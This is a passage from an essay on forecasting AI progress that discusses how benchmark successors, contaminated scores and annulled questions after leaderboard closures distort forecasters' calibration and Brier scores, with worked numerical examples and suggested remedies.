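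The 2026 survey has rules for benchmark changes and contaminated scores. Its question about METR's doubling time, copied in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, switches to a new suite if that suite is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. Lifland can also adjust or disqualify scores that contamination has substantially raised. Manifold's version of the question about Epoch's index also lets the resolver declare the result ambiguous instead of adjusting the scores.

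The METR clause became relevant four days after the survey closed on 25 January 2026, when METR released Time Horizon 1.1. A trader noticed that higher figures for late 2025 would make the 2026 doubling time look longer. For instance, if the record reached 20 hours after a year, the doubling time would be 5.8 months measured from Opus 4.5's old figure of 289 minutes, but 6.3 months measured from its new figure of 320 minutes. That would move the answer from one range on Manifold to the next. The survey fits a line through a year of records, so the actual effect would differ.

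These rules are better than those of the 2025 survey, but "comparable difficulty" still leaves a lot to Lifland's judgment. GPT-5's 55% gain suggests that some new tasks were easier for it than old ones of similar length. Comparing models' success rates on old and new tasks that take people about an hour would be a more definite test.

### Annulled questions and track records

Annulling a question is fair to a forecaster who couldn't have foreseen the closure, but it can make a group of forecasts look better or worse than it was.

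Annulling questions when a leaderboard closes can make a forecaster look better calibrated than they are. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance to each of ten questions about whether models will pass a threshold, each on a different leaderboard. Models pass six of the thresholds, but four of those six leaderboards close before the deadline. The platform annuls those four questions, although other evaluators later confirm that models passed the thresholds. Two of the six remaining forecasts came true, so the forecaster looks well calibrated at 33%, even though the rate across all ten was 60%.

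Annulment also improves the forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. The score is 0.28 for all ten forecasts and 0.23 for the six that remain. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so annulment moves the forecaster from worse than that baseline to better. Ten forecasts are too few to establish that someone is badly calibrated, but with 100 in the same proportions, the distortion would be just as large and luck would no longer be a good explanation for the poor score.

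If closures were unrelated to the results, annulment would leave about 3.6 successes in six on average, which is still 60%. Annulment distorts the scores when saturated benchmarks are more likely to close, because it then rewards forecasters who underestimated progress.

Annulling a single question can noticeably change the score for a small set. The 2025 survey had four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. Three resolved Yes, with median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, giving a Brier score of 0.26. The fourth, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% and was annulled. Including it would have lowered the score to 0.23 if it had resolved No and raised it to 0.28 if it had resolved Yes.

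Anyone publishing a track record should therefore report how many questions they left out and why. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Questions that are still open have to be left out, but readers also need to know how many had lost their source. In the example of ten forecasts, a reader who knew only that four were missing could still work out that the true rate was between 20% and 60%.

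### What forecasters can do

The most useful step is to restate the old forecast on the new measure on the day of the switch, before any new model has a score on it. For example, a forecast of a 20-hour record on METR's original tasks would convert to 22 hours using Opus 4.5, 26 using o3 and 31 using GPT-5, which are models scored on both measures. The forecaster could publish that range, choose 26 as the new median, and treat any later change as a response to new evidence.

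This works only if the forecaster adds no new opinions while translating the forecast. A forecast from a statistical model is easier to restate because its creators can change one input at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland could have published their medians after each of the changes in April. Their website lets readers enter their own values, so outsiders can attempt a similar breakdown.

If the operator reports both measures for a common period, scores from two or three major releases are better evidence than any translation.

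When several substitutes are plausible, a forecaster can be scored on each. A forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.16 if the question resolves Yes and 0.36 if it resolves No. If two of three substitutes resolve Yes and one resolves No, the average is 0.23, and publishing all three results shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Forecasters should be able to give a separate probability for each substitute. Otherwise, someone who thinks one has an 80% chance of resolving Yes and another has a 40% chance would have to enter a single number for both, such as 60%.

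A later forecast can sometimes replace a missing result. In 2023, before the results were known, Steinhardt compared the 2022 tournament's forecasts of 2024 MATH and MMLU scores with the latest forecasts on Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. A well-calibrated group should expect that chance to be 5%. If a leaderboard closed, an old forecast could similarly be compared with the crowd's last forecast before the closure. This is only a stopgap, since the crowd may be wrong too, but it preserves some information that annulment would discard.

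Forecasters can also give separate probabilities for AI capability and for the measure's survival. On Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, one user reported a rough poll of METR staff about the end of 2026. The 12 respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the record would exceed 16 hours, assuming that METR still published something comparable. They put the chance that the question would have a clear answer at only about 60%. Reporting only the product of the two, 41%, would be much less informative than reporting them separately.

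A translated forecast needs a wider interval than the original. If the original forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and the link has an independent error of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is sqrt(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58. For a median score of 60%, the 80% interval grows from 44–74% to 42–76%. A link error of 0.5 would widen it to 38–79%. The same link error widens the interval of a precise forecast much more than that of a very uncertain one.

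The 2025 survey suggests that ordinary intervals can be wide enough to cover some changes in measurement. Epoch AI found that people's 80% intervals contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, averaging 81%. But everyone was predicting the same five results, so this is much weaker evidence than hundreds of intervals for separate results would be. Forecasters should also widen their intervals at the time of the switch, because widening them after seeing the score can turn almost any miss into a success.
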